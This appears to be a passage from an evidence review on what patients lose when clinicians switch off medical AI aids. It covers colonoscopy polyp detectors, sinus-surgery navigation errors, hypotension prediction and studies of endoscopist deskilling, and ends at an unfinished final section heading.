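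The boxes made people more likely to mistake normal bowel for a polyp. The median participant did so in four clips without AI and in six with it, and the number rose for both novices and experienced participants. Participants made this mistake significantly more often when a false box stayed up for more than a second. They could ignore shorter ones fairly well, and looked at them for only a quarter of the time they were on screen. The brief flashes that annoy endoscopists may therefore impair their judgement less than the few false boxes that persist.

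The participants gained very little from the AI to offset these extra mistakes. GI Genius marked polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds, but participants pressed the button after 2.90 seconds with the boxes, about the same as the 2.97 seconds they took without them. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants spent the time saved checking whether each box was right. Participants also found no more polyps with the AI, but this part of the test was too easy to show a benefit, because the median participant found 16 of the 17 polyps without help.

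With the boxes on, participants' eyes also moved less. The median distance their gaze travelled fell from 249 to 233 cm across all clips, and from 369 to 330 cm, or about 11%, in clips without polyps. Troya and colleagues interpret this as participants holding their gaze steady, presumably while waiting for a box to appear. Because detectors miss some polyps, a viewer who scans less is less likely to catch the ones left unmarked, especially near the edge of the picture. The experiment can't show that this happened, since participants missed hardly any polyps with or without the boxes. Their eyes may also have moved less only because the boxes led them more directly to suspicious areas.

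All of this evidence comes from people watching recordings. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* criticises earlier work for relying on clips, which leave out the demands of steering and searching at the same time. It therefore adds gaze recordings from 80 video segments of live procedures, which other researchers can analyse. The registry entry *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI )Assisted Polyp Detection* lists a completed study of gaze during live colonoscopy with AI at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, with 52 participants enrolled, but the results do not seem to have appeared yet. Until they do, nobody can say with much confidence whether endoscopists scan less with AI when they control the camera themselves, as they might move their eyes less but search more by moving the endoscope.

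If endoscopists do scan less, feedback might correct it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes the EYE-SIGHT trial, which randomly assigned 400 patients at four institutions to ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which eye tracking and feedback guided the endoscopist's gaze during withdrawal. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without it, and the mean number of adenomas found per colonoscopy was 1.34 with guidance and 0.95 without. This suggests that where endoscopists look strongly affects detection, and that they can change it. But the trial compared gaze guidance with usual practice, so it doesn't show whether guidance would undo a narrowing of gaze caused by AI boxes. Gaze guidance would also add another prompt for endoscopists who may already have too many.

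### A misplaced guide during an irreversible step

A false box during colonoscopy usually leads only to a closer look or an unnecessary biopsy. In sinus surgery, an error of a few millimetres can open an artery or make the fluid around the brain leak. Surgeons often do this surgery with a navigation system that tracks their instruments and shows the tip's position on a scan of the patient's head. If the displayed position is wrong and the surgeon trusts it, she may do permanent damage before she notices a problem.

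The most prominent allegations of this kind concern the TruDi Navigation System. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined FDA reports and court records about the system. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. Before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most cases the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull.

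Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in June 2022 and May 2023 have sued in Texas. Each alleges that the surgeon damaged a carotid artery while using TruDi and that its AI contributed. In the first case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The second patient also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations or see the records, which are under a protective order. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device.

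The rise from eight reports to more than 100 can't establish that the AI made TruDi more dangerous. *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA's guide to such reports, warns against using them to measure how often a device fails, to compare devices or to track changes over time. Hospitals and manufacturers do not report every event, the FDA does not verify that the device caused the harm, and nobody records how often surgeons used the device. If many more surgeons were using TruDi after 2021, reports would have risen even if the risk had not changed. The agency can also receive several reports about a single incident.

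Acclarent says the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concern the instrument's location, which depends mainly on tracking and calibration. A tracking or calibration error could mislead a surgeon even in a system without AI. The plaintiffs, however, allege that adding the AI made the whole system less reliable.

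Recall records show that TruDi had location problems with other causes. In November 2021, just after promoting the new AI features, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments because of incorrect calibration. If the surgeon did not detect the error, it could have led to damage to the carotid artery, among other harms (RegDataLab, 2021). Another recall notice warns that the system might not meet its specified accuracy with certain combinations of instrument adapter and patient tracker (FDA, 2025).

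A third recall did involve software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a mismatch between the actual and displayed positions of the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument. It attributes the mismatch to a software design change and does not mention AI. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed a new version. None of these recalls is known to explain either stroke, but they show that a marker can be misplaced for many reasons, so a report that the display was wrong seldom reveals which part of the system failed.

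Misplaced markers are also a problem for sinus navigation in general. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) analysed 1,565 FDA reports on all such systems, filed from 2018 onwards. Imprecision accounted for 427 of the 1,834 device problems in these reports. Only 23 events were injuries or other complications in patients, and 14 of these were leaks of brain fluid. The odds of a leak were about 16 times as high when the reported problem was imprecision as when it was another device fault, though with so few leaks the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 74.

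In the same analysis, surgeons were more likely to abandon navigation when it was imprecise than when it had other faults. Abandoning navigation is like switching off the polyp boxes, and it works only if the surgeon notices the error. The FDA recommends a simple test for this, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017) passed on to its members. The surgeon repeatedly places the instrument's tip on a landmark she can identify by eye during the operation and compares its real position with the one on the screen. If the two positions still differ after troubleshooting, she should not rely on the system.

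Touching a landmark will usually reveal a tracking error, but it is a weaker safeguard against mistakes in what an AI adds to the picture. A system could place the instrument tip perfectly and still mislabel an artery or draw a path too close to one, and touching a landmark elsewhere would not reveal the mistake. For AI-drawn anatomy, the surgeon would need to check the particular structure she is about to rely on. That check is hardest when the structure is hidden behind bone or tissue, which is also when the guidance is most valuable.

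Turning off navigation altogether also carries a risk. *Skull-Base Surgery*, a review of surgical navigation, cites a meta-analysis of sinus operations with and without image-guided navigation. The odds of a major complication with navigation were about a third of those without it (an odds ratio of 0.36), and *Skull-Base Surgery* gives a similar figure for injuries around the eye. The meta-analysis compared navigation with no navigation, so it can't show whether adding AI makes navigation safer or more dangerous. But it suggests that a surgeon who distrusts an AI feature would do better to switch off only that feature, if the system allows it, and keep using the rest of the navigation.

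## What does the patient lose when the AI display is off?

When an endoscopist switches off a polyp detector, her patient loses whatever it would have helped her find. The best estimates of that loss come from trials that compared whole colonoscopies with and without AI, so they are a rougher guide to the effect of turning the detector off for a few minutes.

### What the colonoscopy trials found

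*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. With AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. Withdrawing the colonoscope took about half a minute longer with AI.

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) doesn't show how many adenomas endoscopists still miss. Six trials with about 2,000 patients measured this by examining each patient twice in a row and counting the adenomas found only on the second examination. Endoscopists missed 35% of adenomas without AI and 16% with it. Miss rates vary a lot between studies, so the reduction by about half is probably more informative than either figure.

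The gain is much smaller for the growths most likely to become cancer. Endoscopists found advanced growths, which are large or have worrying features under the microscope, in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without it. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.13 with AI and 0.12 without, a difference that could be due to chance. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance for the National Health Service in England, reports no statistically significant gain in advanced adenomas for any single product.

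Evidence conflicts on whether AI helps endoscopists find sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, hard to see and can also become cancerous. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes two analyses of 48 trials each. In one, endoscopists found more of these lesions with ENDO-AID and GI Genius, but the other showed no significant improvement with any product.

AI also leads endoscopists to find more growths that would never have become cancer. In the pooled trials, they found non-neoplastic polyps in 34.0% of patients with AI and 28.8% without it, and they usually remove what they find. But *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates of such removals, 4.6% with AI and 4.1% without. These much lower rates suggest that researchers define unnecessary removal differently.

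Hsu's trial took place at four Taiwanese hospitals where endoscopists already found adenomas in more than half of their patients. Among 1,356 patients, the adenoma detection rate was 58.5% with AI and 53.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. About three quarters of the extra adenomas were 5 mm or smaller. Endoscopists who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies seemed to benefit most, with a detection rate of 58.0% with AI and 47.9% without.

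### Why one trial used a sham detector

In most trials, the endoscopist knows which patients are getting AI because she can see the boxes on her screen. She may search those patients more carefully because she hopes the new technology will work. The boxes could also raise detection just by making her slow down, even if they appeared in the wrong places.

*Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial designed to deal with both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 1,010 patients at a hospital in Sichuan, China, to a real detector or a sham one. Van Berkel and colleagues explain that the sham was software trained to mark things that look like polyps but are not, such as bubbles and creases. The alerts appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported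 them to the endoscopist. Neither the endoscopist nor the patient knew which system was running.

Endoscopists found adenomas in 165 of 484 patients with the real detector (34%) and 132 of 478 with the sham (28%). Because both groups had interruptions and the endoscopists could not tell the groups apart, the difference should come from the real detector pointing out polyps. The relative gain was about 23%, close to the 21% in the pooled trials, so enthusiasm for AI probably doesn't explain most of the benefit in those trials. However, this trial took place at a single hospital, and its results are also consistent with a very small gain.

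A sham detector also differs from one that is off because it produces useless alerts. These may have distracted the endoscopists, which would exaggerate the benefit of the real detector. They may equally have prompted extra looks that found real polyps nearby, which would make the benefit seem smaller than it is.

The endoscopists found more adenomas even though the monitors were arranged so that they never saw the AI's boxes. An endoscopist who can't stand the overlay might therefore keep much of the benefit if her department could spare a colleague to watch it for her.

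### Why the gain is often smaller in routine practice

The largest study of routine use is *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026). The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) gave GI Genius to 42 randomly selected facilities, and the study compared them with 97 others, using about 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after the devices arrived. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. This is a clear benefit, but well below the eight-point gain in the pooled trials.

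Other studies in ordinary settings found little or no improvement in ADR with AI. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* reports an ADR at Stanford of 40.1% with the detector and 41.8% in the period before it. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where the rates were 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten experienced examiners had rates of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without.

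Chance could account for much of this disagreement. The seven-hospital trial analysed only 497 patients, so its margin of error is roughly nine points either way. Its result is therefore compatible with the VA's gain, and even with the gain in the pooled trials. The Stanford result is also compatible with the VA's. These studies are weak evidence that AI fails in practice, but they count against assuming that every department will gain eight points.

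The average gain also falls when clinicians leave the AI off. If the AI adds eight points when it is on, but endoscopists use it in only half of their examinations, the department's ADR will rise by only four. The VA had no record of whether the AI was on during each colonoscopy, so its 4.9-point gain is the effect of having a device available. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three quarters of 124 surveyed endoscopists said they used the AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. The gain with the AI on was therefore probably somewhat larger than 4.9 points. Low use can't explain the Stanford result, because endoscopists there used the AI almost every time.

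The Stanford researchers suspected that the endoscopists' behaviour had changed. Some may have dismissed real adenomas because the software had not marked them, or dismissed correct boxes. The researchers worried most that endoscopists had trusted the AI to ensure a good examination and unconsciously taken less care to expose the bowel wall. In the earlier trials, the endoscopists knew that researchers were testing a new technology, so they may have exposed the wall more carefully. The Stanford study did not measure exposure, so this explanation is a guess.

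Skilled endoscopists may also have less to gain from AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a trial in 733 patients with an inherited high risk of bowel cancer, all examined at expert centres. The ADR was 34% with AI and 31% without, not a significant difference. The examinations were slow and thorough, with withdrawal times averaging around 15 minutes. But the VA found similar gains among endoscopists with low and high starting ADRs, including those already above 65%, so patients of skilled endoscopists may still lose something when the display is off.

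### Missed adenomas per 1,000 colonoscopies

Suppose endoscopists perform 1,000 colonoscopies with the AI off throughout. At the pooled rates, they would find at least one adenoma in 367 patients, compared with 447 with the AI on. That means 80 more patients who have an adenoma would go home with none found. Other evidence gives smaller differences.

| Comparison | ADR with AI | ADR without AI | Additional patients per 1,000 whose adenomas all go unfound |
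|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials, Bretthauer and colleagues | 44.7% | 36.7% | 80 |
| Sham-controlled trial, Wang and colleagues | 34.1% | 27.6% | 65 |
| Taiwanese trial, Hsu and colleagues | 58.5% | 53.3% | 52 |
| VA facilities, Dominitz and colleagues | 54.9% | 50.0% (expected from the trend elsewhere) | 49 |
| *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* | 38.4% | 37.7% | 7 |

The calculation assumes that the department's patients and endoscopists resemble those in the study, and that an endoscopist who turns the AI off searches as well as one in the study's comparison group. The calculation would overstate the loss if she turned the AI off mainly when it was marking only bubbles. Each figure is a net difference, so it already accounts for any adenomas that endoscopists overlook because of the AI.

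Counting patients with at least one detected adenoma overlooks adenomas missed in patients who had another one removed. In the pooled trials, doctors found an average of 0.87 adenomas per colonoscopy with AI and 0.65 without, or 220 more per 1,000 examinations. With AI, they found advanced growths in only about 12 more patients per 1,000.

If the AI is off for only a quarter of the withdrawal, the simplest estimate is a quarter of the loss, or 20 patients per 1,000. This assumes that the AI helps equally along the whole bowel, which may not be true. In Hsu's trial, AI significantly increased detection only in the first part of the colon inspected during withdrawal. Patients might therefore lose less if the AI is switched off near the end than near the start, but the trial did not test this.

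### Why guideline bodies disagree

Most missed adenomas never become cancer, so most of the 80 patients with a missed adenoma would not be harmed by it. To estimate the effect on cancer, researchers simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years. Per 10,000 patients, the model predicted 71 bowel cancers with AI instead of 82 without it, and 13 deaths instead of 15. It also predicted that 635 more patients per 10,000 would need follow-up colonoscopies with AI, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The uncertainty ranges for both cancers and deaths include a slight increase with AI.

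Three guideline panels drew different conclusions from this evidence in early 2025. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) weakly recommended AI, by 13 votes to six. The *BMJ* Rapid Recommendations panel weakly recommended against using it routinely. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation, and its *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* cites very low certainty about long-term outcomes.

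The disagreement was mostly about values. ESGE's majority thought that well-informed patients would accept more follow-up for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The *BMJ* panel thought that most would refuse, as esanum's *New guideline* reports. Neither panel had studies of what patients want from AI in colonoscopy, so both had to guess. *Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025) points out that ESGE's panel had only clinicians, while the AGA's added specialists in research methods and the *BMJ*'s included patients as well. Clinicians who look for polyps every day may well find a missed one harder to accept than an extra colonoscopy, but three panels are too few to show that membership decided the recommendations.

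It is also disputed whether a higher ADR prevents cancer when the increase comes from AI. The simulation assumed that it does, based on the observed link between endoscopists' detection rates and their patients' later cancers. Clinical experts told NICE that this link predates AI and probably reflects good technique. An endoscopist with good technique exposes more of the bowel wall and so finds more growths of every kind, whereas AI can only mark what the camera already shows. One expert added that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. If these experts are right, even the estimate of 11 cancers prevented per 10,000 patients is too high.

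Direct evidence on cancer is only starting to appear. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records in which the rate of interval cancer after AI-assisted colonoscopy was nearly half the rate in earlier practice. But the researchers compared patients from 2015–2019 with patients from 2022–2025, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. Equipment and training may have improved between those periods, and the recent patients have had less time to develop cancer. The drop is also much larger than expected from a rise of a few points in the adenoma detection rate, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it.

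Newer guidance hasn't settled the matter. NICE allows the National Health Service to use six detectors for four years while their makers collect evidence, including on cancers found after colonoscopy. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy released draft guidance for comment in June 2026 (ASGE, 2026). The AGA tells clinicians not to feel obligated to use AI. A weak recommendation, for or against, also leaves the choice to the clinician and patient, so none of these panels treats a colonoscopy without AI as substandard.

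### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

An anaesthetist who silences a blood-pressure prediction loses warning time. The Hypotension Prediction Index, an AI score, can warn of a fall in blood pressure up to 15 minutes ahead. Trials usually define low blood pressure as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg.

Acting on the warnings reduces low blood pressure. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pooled 11 randomised trials and found that patients had fewer episodes and spent less time below the blood pressure threshold. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* reports a pilot trial with 25 patients per group, in which the median time below the threshold was 7 minutes with the index and 46 without. However, the index came with a treatment plan,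 and the anaesthetists in the comparison group could not see the advanced monitoring. Some of the 39-minute difference may therefore be due to the plan or the extra measurements rather than the prediction.

The trials have not shown that patients recover better. The pooled analysis found no significant difference in acute kidney injury, one of the main harms that low blood pressure might cause. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 patients having lung surgery, in which a score of 70% or more triggered a fixed sequence of checks. Anaesthetists gave fluid if measurements suggested it would help, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat if the heart was pumping too little blood, and a drug to narrow the blood vessels if pressure was low despite adequate flow. Patients had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure, but five of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with three of 71 under standard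 care.

That trial had eight cases in total, too few to detect a modest benefit or harm. The threshold for low blood pressure may also be too mild to matter much. *Effectiveness of hypotension prediction index software in reducing intraoperative hypotension* cites evidence that the risk of heart and kidney injury rises substantially below 55 to 60 mmHg, and that these injuries are more closely associated with patients' health before surgery than with their blood pressure during it. On present evidence, a patient whose anaesthetist turns off the prediction will probably spend longer with low blood pressure, but nobody has shown that this leads to more injuries.

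### When nobody notices that the display is off

All these estimates describe endoscopists and anaesthetists working without AI under a study's rules. A clinician who wrongly believes the AI is on could do worse. She doesn't have the detector's help, and she may also search less carefully because she expects it to catch what she misses. An endoscopist might take the absence of boxes on the screen to mean that the bowel is normal. If long use of AI also weakens unaided detection, as a Polish study suggests, the loss would be larger.

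No trial seems to have measured what happens when clinicians wrongly believe that a working AI is assisting them. The sham group in Wang's trial comes closest, because those endoscopists didn't know they were working without useful AI. But they still heard alerts, and the trial had no group that knowingly worked without AI, so it can't show whether false reassurance made them miss more lesions.

An endoscopist could easily leave a detector off by mistake after removing a polyp. In Hsu's trial, endoscopists using AI found almost two polyps per patient. At that rate, an endoscopist who turned the boxes off by hand for every removal would have to remember to turn them back on about twice per examination, each time just after the most delicate part of the work. If she forgot after the first polyp, she would inspect the rest of the bowel without AI.

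Her colleagues may not notice either. Van Berkel and colleagues cite studies in which an experienced endoscopy nurse or another second observer improved detection. A nurse who thinks the AI is on may watch the screen less closely, so turning it off without telling the nurse could cost the patient both the AI's alerts and some of the nurse's vigilance. The risk would be greatest with an arrangement like Wang's, where the endoscopist relies on someone else to report the alerts and can't tell whether the display is off or just has no alerts.

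Turning the display back on may not recover what the patient missed while it was off. A polyp that passed out of view while the AI's detection boxes were off stays unmarked unless the endoscopist goes back. If a blood-pressure warning arrives while the display is hidden, the pressure may already have fallen by the time the anaesthetist restores the display.

The closest documented harm comes from silenced patient monitors. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, a 2013 safety alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died. Staff had wrongly turned alarms off in 36 of the events. The *Boston Globe* reported that a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died in January 2010 after his heart slowed over about 20 minutes and stopped. Someone had left his bedside monitor's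 main alarm off, and none of the ten nurses on duty could recall noticing the fainter warnings elsewhere on the ward.

These cases show that staff can forget a silenced alarm and that colleagues can go on relying on it, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a hidden AI display would do. A heart monitor responds to an emergency that can kill within minutes, often when nobody is at the bedside. An endoscopist, by contrast, is already looking at the picture the AI analyses, and a missed polyp would take years to become dangerous, if it ever did. Blood-pressure prediction is more like a heart monitor, but an anaesthetist who silences the prediction normally still has the ordinary low-pressure alarm, which sounds once the pressure has fallen. The Joint Commission's reports also can't provide a rate of harm even for monitors, because they were mostly voluntary and don't include the many times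 that staff silenced an alarm and nothing happened.

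## Does working with AI weaken performance without it?

Deskilling is a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with automated help. If it happens in colonoscopy, an endoscopist who switches off the AI's boxes will find less than she did before she started using them. After months of working with AI, she may also search less well without it than the doctors in the trials' comparison groups did.

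### The Polish study

The main evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study used records from four Polish centres that introduced the ENDO-AID detector in late 2021 as part of a trial of AI in cancer screening. The detector came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, for both trial participants and patients with symptoms. The endoscopists therefore kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, which could be compared with those from the three months before it was introduced. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, because the endoscopists were still getting used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

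Before AI was introduced, clinicians found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before AI (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

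The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The endoscopists may therefore have been missing mostly small growths, but advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not rule out a fall of nearly half in their detection.

On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). Simple deskilling does not easily explain this result, because AI raises detection in most trials, yet these endoscopists did no better with it than they had without it a few months earlier, and possibly worse. Exposure to AI may have weakened their searching so much that the boxes could not make up for it. But if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, the rate would also have fallen, both on days with AI and on days without it.

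### What else could explain the fall

The patients changed between the study's two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a busier schedule could have given the doctors less time or made them more tired. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the study's count did. The records did not include withdrawal times, which would have been the best evidence of whether the doctors were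 rushing.

The new patients may matter more than the workload. Their median age was 59, compared with 62 before. In this study, endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The new patients also included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age into only two bands, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come.

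In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) thinks some of this confounding probably remains. She also objects that Budzyń and colleagues did not describe in detail how they selected patients. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the first period. These numbers are surprisingly even for separate clinics that included every eligible patient. If each centre supplied a batch of about 200, the rise to 1,382 is poor evidence of a heavier workload.

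Rates fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. The researchers told The Hospitalist that this consistency "points to a genuine change in behavior". It makes it somewhat less likely that one bad clinic produced the result, but it is weaker evidence against explanations that would affect every centre at once, such as the end of screening or the seasonal variation that *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, raises.

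The falls also varied widely. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the larger falls at the better centres, since unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But it does not easily explain the overall fall, because nobody chose these centres for their high rates.

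### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. A habit like this might disappear within days of someone pointing it out, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

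Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on something else. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish figures give it little support, since better exposure of the bowel wall should have helped on days without AI too.

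A more specific explanation involves eye movements. Troya's participants moved their eyes less when they had AI boxes, and Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that endoscopists look for markings instead of polyps. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* describes evidence that more experienced endoscopists, and those who find more lesions, look more at the edges of the picture. An endoscopist who got used to waiting for boxes might keep looking near the centre even without them. However, Troya's team tracked eye movements while the AI was on. Testing this explanation would require comparing endoscopists' unaided gaze before and after months of working with AI, and no published study appears to have done this.

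In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They still suggest that deskilling may have inflated the benefit of AI in the randomised trials. If endoscopists in those trials alternated between AI and unaided work, their unaided results may have been worse than those of ordinary colonoscopy. Zhou answers that nobody can tell without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI. In the Veterans Health Administration study, facilities that received AI improved on their own earlier detection rate while the other facilities did not, which suggests that deskilling can't account for the whole benefit.

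### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with GI Genius, then without AI again. Yuichi Mori is an author of both this trial and the Polish study, so the difference between them is not a dispute between rival research groups. The Norwegian team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

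| Endoscopists | What they had to find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, all experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Budzyń and colleagues |
| Norwegian, over 1,000 colonoscopies | Polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Norwegian, 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | Polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | Pedersen and colleagues |

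Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The odds ratio for the experienced endoscopists was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among them, though a smaller one is possible. Three of these six endoscopists did worse afterwards and three did better.

The less experienced group's results are harder to interpret. Their final phase came on average 17 months after the first, and they would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

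The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. If the Polish endoscopists missed mainly small adenomas, a count of polyps of 5 mm or more would not have detected the same problem in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues instead point to timing, and suggest that deskilling may fade once AI is removed. The Polish researchers measured unaided work while the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and the Norwegians measured it after AI had been removed. This explanation would fit both results, but nobody has tested it. The Polish study did not follow the endoscopists after AI use stopped, and the Norwegian study did not measure unaided work during the AI phase, so neither could have recorded both a decline and a recovery.

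A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because colonoscopies with and without AI took place during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) analysed three years of colonoscopies at a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. They then tracked detection with a cumulative sum, which is a running total of results against a target. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of that total. In unaided colonoscopies, endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI kept improving, while those who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined.

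This is the best evidence against lasting deskilling, because three years is long enough for skills to fade. But as Pedersen and colleagues note, endoscopists could also have improved for other reasons in that time, and the study had no group that never used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but warns that the study covered one centre, left out beginners and had developers of the software on its team. The editorial also misreports the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced.

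A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same Japanese data. Endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas in the group without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter proposes that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. Distraction seems unlikely to have hidden half of the cancers, which are usually much easier to see than small polyps. The study did not assign patients at random, so a more plausible explanation is that more patients with cancer happened to go to the rooms without AI. If so, the matching did not make the groups as similar as intended.

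### Trainees

Experienced endoscopists could lose skills by relying on AI, while trainees might never acquire them. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial that calls AI a possible crutch, which could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the AI is unavailable.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later detected more lesions without it than doctors who had trained unaided. At one Polish centre, three doctors trained with the AI system ENDO-AID and three without it, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions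 in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, had taught the trainees to inspect the bowel wall more carefully.

This evidence is weaker than the 6,000 patients make it seem, because each group had only three doctors. One talented trainee or one good mentor could produce much of the gap, and the researchers had no record of how well the six doctors had performed during training. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting harm from learning with AI.

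### What this means for switching the AI off

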